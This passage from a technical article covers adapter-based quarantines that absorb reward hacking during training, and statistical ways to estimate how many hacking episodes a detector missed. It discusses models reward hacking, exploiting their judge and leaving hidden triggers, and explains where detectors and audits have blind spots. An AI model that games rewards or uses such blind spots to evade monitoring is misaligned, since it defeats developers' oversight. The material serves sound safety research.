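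However, the deployed model solved only about 17% of the problems. In a control with the starting directions reversed, it hacked at a rate of 0.22 and solved 15%. The difference between these results is small, so it is only weak evidence that the outcome depended on pointing the quarantine towards cheating.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the quarantine a much stronger head start by training it on a separate dataset that shows only the unwanted trait. The quarantine is an inoculation adapter, the same kind of frozen quarantine that Ward and colleagues compared with GRAFT, but they trained theirs differently. A new adapter then learns the intended task from data that show both wanted and unwanted traits. No detector has to judge the task data, but the developer must know the unwanted trait in advance and be able to collect examples of it.

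The frozen adapter was tested in nine setups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one, a model learned to answer in French from translated advice on extreme sports, much of it dangerous, without becoming broadly misaligned. On average, the adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting did, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A random adapter of the same magnitude had almost no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait had much less effect than one trained on the unwanted trait.

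The method also worked in a case that inoculation prompting can't handle. One model learned French from text written entirely in a cipher that it could not write when asked. The frozen adapter largely kept the cipher out of the deployed model, while an inoculation prompt asking for the cipher did not.

Riché and colleagues also built two versions with soft gates. In the gated version, a small trainable layer sets a weight from 0 to 1 for each component of the frozen adapter at each token. These gates start at 0.5, and their learning rate is 30 times the task adapter's. In the complementary version, a gate g multiplies the frozen adapter's contribution and 1 − g multiplies the task adapter's. Where g is 0.9, the task adapter's update shrinks to about a tenth, all else being equal, which is close to a quarantine with w = 0.9.

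| Version | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Learned least | Suppressed most | None found |
| Gated | Learned more | Suppressed less | A few weak ones |
| Complementary gates | Learned about as well as in ordinary training | Suppressed least | Clear in two of three setups |

The hidden triggers are prompts that bring out the unwanted trait without asking for it. Even with complementary gates, these triggers were much weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

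Like the looser seals, these gates improved the wanted trait but weakened isolation. They come closest to testing a soft gate, but they learn from the training loss rather than from a detector. A gate opens wherever the frozen adapter helps to predict the next token, whether or not the text is bad. A gate that followed a well-calibrated detector might behave quite differently.

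## How can a developer estimate what the detector missed?

A developer knows how many episodes the detector flagged, but not how many bad ones it missed or how much the missed ones affected the deployed weights. Residual exposure depends on both unknowns, and a training run can show no obvious problems even when neither is small.

Ward and colleagues tried choosing a model for the number puzzle using only results that a developer could see. They scored each model by its average reward minus twice its rate of flagged hacks. Excluding GRAFT, the highest-scoring model was trained with a reward penalty and hacked on 28% of attempts. The score favours this kind of model because a hack that the detector misses counts as much as an honest solution and more than an honest failure.

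### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Some positive results are real cases and the rest are false alarms, so

flag rate = bs + (1 − b)f

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

b = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

In the illustrative run, the detector flags 5.9% of episodes. With 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, the estimated base rate of bad episodes is (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 5%. The detector misses a fifth of these, which is 1% of all episodes.

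The estimate is only as reliable as the assumed error rates. The next table applies the formula to the same 5.9% flag rate with different error rates.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated base rate | Missed, as a share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 1% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If the true sensitivity is 50%, the detector misses four times as many bad episodes as the developer believes, and the developer cannot tell this from the flag rate.

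When misbehaviour is rare, errors in the assumed false-alarm rate matter more. At a base rate of 0.5%, the same detector would flag 2.39% of episodes, and most of those flags would be false alarms. A developer who assumed a false-alarm rate of 1.5% instead of the true 2% would estimate a base rate of 1.1%, while assuming 2.5% would give a negative estimate. Measuring a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 clean episodes.

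A medical example shows how much uncertainty a small validation study can add. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the same rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with any rate from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

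AI researchers have begun to apply the same correction to language models used as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating a judge's error rates from examples that humans have also labelled and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity is not much higher than the false-alarm rate. Reusing one set of labels for several models also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. That assumption is doubtful in reinforcement learning, where the model changes throughout training and may learn to exploit the judge.

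Researchers have been cautious about the corrected figures. *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures how often AI agents overstep the limits of an assignment, reports them only as a sensitivity analysis. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of the judge's specificity on one film catalogue rested on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

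No correction can help when a detector flags nothing, because the estimated defect rate is then zero or negative whatever sensitivity the developer assumes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

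The same thing would happen with the model that won Ward and colleagues' selection exercise. Before reinforcement learning, the detector caught about 43% of hacks and raised no false alarms. The reward penalty then eliminated the hacks the detector could catch. A developer who put that 43% sensitivity into the formula would estimate that the model never hacks, when the true rate is 28%.

Some misses are easy to find because the detector recorded the problem but nothing acted on it. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model that reviewed the ordering agent wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A developer can find such misses by reading the detector's notes as well as counting its verdicts.

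### Why measured sensitivity is usually too high

To measure sensitivity, a developer needs examples of misbehaviour. The easiest to collect are those someone has already noticed or a model produced on request. Both kinds may be more blatant than the hacks that emerge in training. In Ward and colleagues' coding experiment, for instance, the hacking attempts came from models explicitly told to hack, and the researchers then removed that instruction from the training records.

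Medical researchers call the resulting error spectrum bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that studies often recruit patients and healthy controls separately. The patients tend to be unusually sick, which inflates sensitivity, and the controls unusually healthy, which inflates specificity. One study of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found a sensitivity of 70%. Other studies that selected patients less systematically reported 100%, perhaps because they left out difficult cases. Wong and colleagues saw a drop at least as large, from 68% to about 30%, when they tested their probe on hacks that emerged in training instead of examples collected beforehand.

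Verification bias arises when researchers mostly check the cases a test has flagged. A developer who investigates only flagged episodes will never find a miss, so the detector will appear to have perfect sensitivity.

Checking a few unflagged cases helps only if the developer scales the results up correctly. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent 400, so that group probably contains about 50 cancers. Scaling up both groups lowers the estimate of the share of cancers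 the scan catches to 57%.

The corrected figure depends on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the estimate would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when few misses are known, which is normal for a good screening test.

### Auditing unflagged episodes

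The most direct way to estimate how much misbehaviour the detector missed is to check a random sample of the episodes it passed. This doesn't require assuming a value for the detector's sensitivity.

In the illustrative run, the detector passes 94,100 episodes, of which 1,000 are bad. An audit of 941 of them, or 1%, would find about 10 bad ones, which gives an estimate of about 1,000 misses. A count of 10 has a 95% interval of about 5 to 18, so the true number of misses could be anywhere from roughly 500 to 1,800. If the developer also knows that 4,000 of the flagged episodes are bad, that range implies a sensitivity between about 69% and 89%.

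An audit that finds no bad episodes still puts an upper limit on the share of unflagged episodes that are bad. If that share is x, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − x)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when x is about 3/n, so after n clean results the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n (the rule of three). For 3,000 clean episodes, the limit is 0.1%. A small audit can be falsely reassuring. In the illustrative run, a sample of 100 unflagged episodes would have a 34% chance of containing no bad ones.

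At ten minutes per episode, an audit of 3,000 episodes would take 500 hours, and halving the limit would double the work. Reinforcement learning requires more checking, because an audit early in training provides little evidence about hacks that appear later. If the developer spreads 3,000 checks evenly over ten stages of training, a clean result at each stage limits the rate there to only 1%.

A large audit can also miss a rare blind spot. Suppose that 20 of the unflagged episodes contain a kind of hack that the quarantine doesn't absorb at all. They would train the deployed weights as much as the 1,000 random misses would at a leak rate of 0.02, but an audit of 3,000 episodes would have about an even chance of including none of them.

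A developer can find more bad episodes for the same effort by sampling suspicious ones more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system samples content at random but is more likely to select items with more views or higher risk scores from the company's detectors. It then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias from this uneven selection. The risk score never determines whether an item breaks the rules, and even items with very low scores can be selected.

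Weighting the audit towards high-scoring episodes makes it easier to find bad episodes just below the threshold, but it can make those with low scores harder to find. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 missed episodes are among the 10,000 with the highest scores below the threshold, and the other 100 are among the remaining 84,100. A simple random audit of 3,000 episodes would find about 32 bad ones, while auditing 1,500 from each group would find about 137. But the chance of finding none of the 100 low-scoring bad episodes would rise from 4% to 17%, and these are the most likely to belong to a blind spot. Since absorption may also be weakest there, a developer should keep a sizeable part of the audit for low-scoring episodes.

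### What the auditor can miss

The rule of three assumes that the auditor recognises every bad episode. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising evidence on the side effects of treatments, recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad episodes, 3,000 clean results give an upper bound of 0.2% on the true rate instead of 0.1%. If the auditor can't recognise some kind of hack, the audit gives no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

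The auditor's misses matter most when they overlap with the detector's. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examined cancer-screening trials that use two tests and found that the bias depends partly on the chance that both miss the same case. A language model that audits another language model could easily share its blind spots. Using a language model as the auditor would be cheap, since Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with one costs less than a tenth as much as human review at comparable quality. But their comparison treats human judgement as the truth, so it can't reveal cases that both the model and the human reviewers miss.

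It is safer for the auditor to use evidence the detector doesn't have. In the number puzzle, Ward and colleagues ran each solution against a separate test that the model could not edit, and Kezendirane replayed the bookkeeping episodes in a simulator. Such checks are hard to build for open-ended tasks, which may have no reliable test of whether the work was done properly.

Auditors also raise false alarms. If an auditor wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes, the measured rate in the illustrative run would be about 2.1%, nearly double the true 1.1%. The developer can also apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the auditor, but the auditor's error rates may depend on how hard the cases are. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, on human reviewers who listen for faults in industrial machinery, reports a false-alarm rate of 58% in a blind test on hard cases. For easily recognised sounds, the researchers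 assumed a rate of 5% to 10%, and corrected each group of recordings separately.

A second reviewer can remove many of the auditor's false alarms. In a later batch of the ordering agent's conversations, Zhang and colleagues had one try to refute each finding, and only 85 of 147 suspected problems were confirmed. Auditors should also work without seeing the detector's verdict, which could influence their own. Mixing flagged episodes into the sample would keep them from guessing the verdict.

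### Measuring the leak rates

The harm from missed episodes depends on their leak rate as well as their number. If an audit puts the share of bad episodes among the 94,100 unflagged ones at no more than 0.1%, the detector missed at most about 94. Those 94 would do as much harm as about 2 ordinary bad episodes if they leak at a rate of 0.02, but as much as 94 if the quarantine absorbs nothing. Narrowing down the leak rate may therefore improve the estimate more than a larger audit would.

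A developer could repeat the calibration that Shilov and colleagues used to measure leakage, which compares the deployed model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of bad data. Each ordinary model needs its own training run. Shilov and colleagues could train a set for each of four model sizes because their largest model had only 64 million parameters. For a large model, a developer would probably have to calibrate on smaller ones and hope that the leak rate is similar at the larger size.

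The doses that matter may also have effects too small to measure. To confirm that 1,000 missed episodes had the effect of 20, a developer would have to detect the effect of 20 bad episodes on an ordinary model. Shilov and colleagues could work with small doses because they measured how well a model predicts Spanish, which changes gradually. A developer could measure the probability the model assigns to a set of known hacks. This may reveal a leak before the model starts to hack, but it doesn't show how often the model would hack.

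Calibration runs that hide labels at random give a developer no information about blind spots. In Ward and colleagues' addition task, GRAFT still beat a reward penalty when the extra misses were random, but failed when the researchers swapped which hacks were visible. A developer could test the effect of a blind spot by hiding every label for one known kind of hack, measuring how much of it reaches the deployed model, and repeating this for each kind. The worst result would be a better guide to an unknown blind spot than the average, although even more of an unknown kind could still reach the deployed model.

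A developer could also plant known bad episodes in the training data, treating half as caught and half as missed, and give each half its own recognisable hack. Testing the deployed model for the two hacks would measure λc and λm separately, provided the developer compares the results with those from ordinary models trained on the same planted episodes. In the closest published equivalent, Shilov and colleagues deliberately left some Spanish text unlabelled.

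Planting hacks takes few extra episodes, but whatever leaks from them stays in the model, so it is better done in a trial run. Planting something harmless, such as an odd turn of phrase, would avoid that problem, but the quarantine may not absorb it the way it absorbs hacks. In reinforcement learning, planted episodes also differ from the model's own attempts. This was a problem in the LessWrong experiment with steering vectors, where almost any direction could pick out the ready-made hacks. A quarantine might likewise absorb planted hacks because of superficial differences, which would make λm look too low. Misses found by an audit make the best plants because the detector actually missed them, but they can't represent kinds of hack that the auditor also overlooked.

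The easiest check is to delete the quarantine and test what remains. This measures misbehaviour directly, but it can't separate new leaks from habits the model already had, so the developer should run the same test on the starting model. The test also needs its own detector. In the coding experiment, a language model judged whether attempts were hacks, and Ward and colleagues had calibrated it on 19 known hacks and 150 other labelled attempts. If the judge recognised only half of all hacks, finding none in 99 tasks would put the upper limit on the hack rate at about 6% instead of about 3%.

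Repeated attempts at one task add less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. For most models, Ward and colleagues ran each of 99 tasks four times when the prompt didn't ask for hacking, and they based their confidence intervals on the 99 task averages for this reason. Four clean attempts at each task would therefore not justify a limit of 3/396, which assumes 396 independent attempts.

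In several of the toy environments, the model with the quarantine still attached kept using hacks that the detector missed. An auditor could read its attempts and list the kinds of hack that training encouraged, and the developer could then check the deployed model for each one. This would still miss behaviour that needs a particular trigger, like the misaligned answers that GPT-4o gave when a user mentioned a fishing trip.
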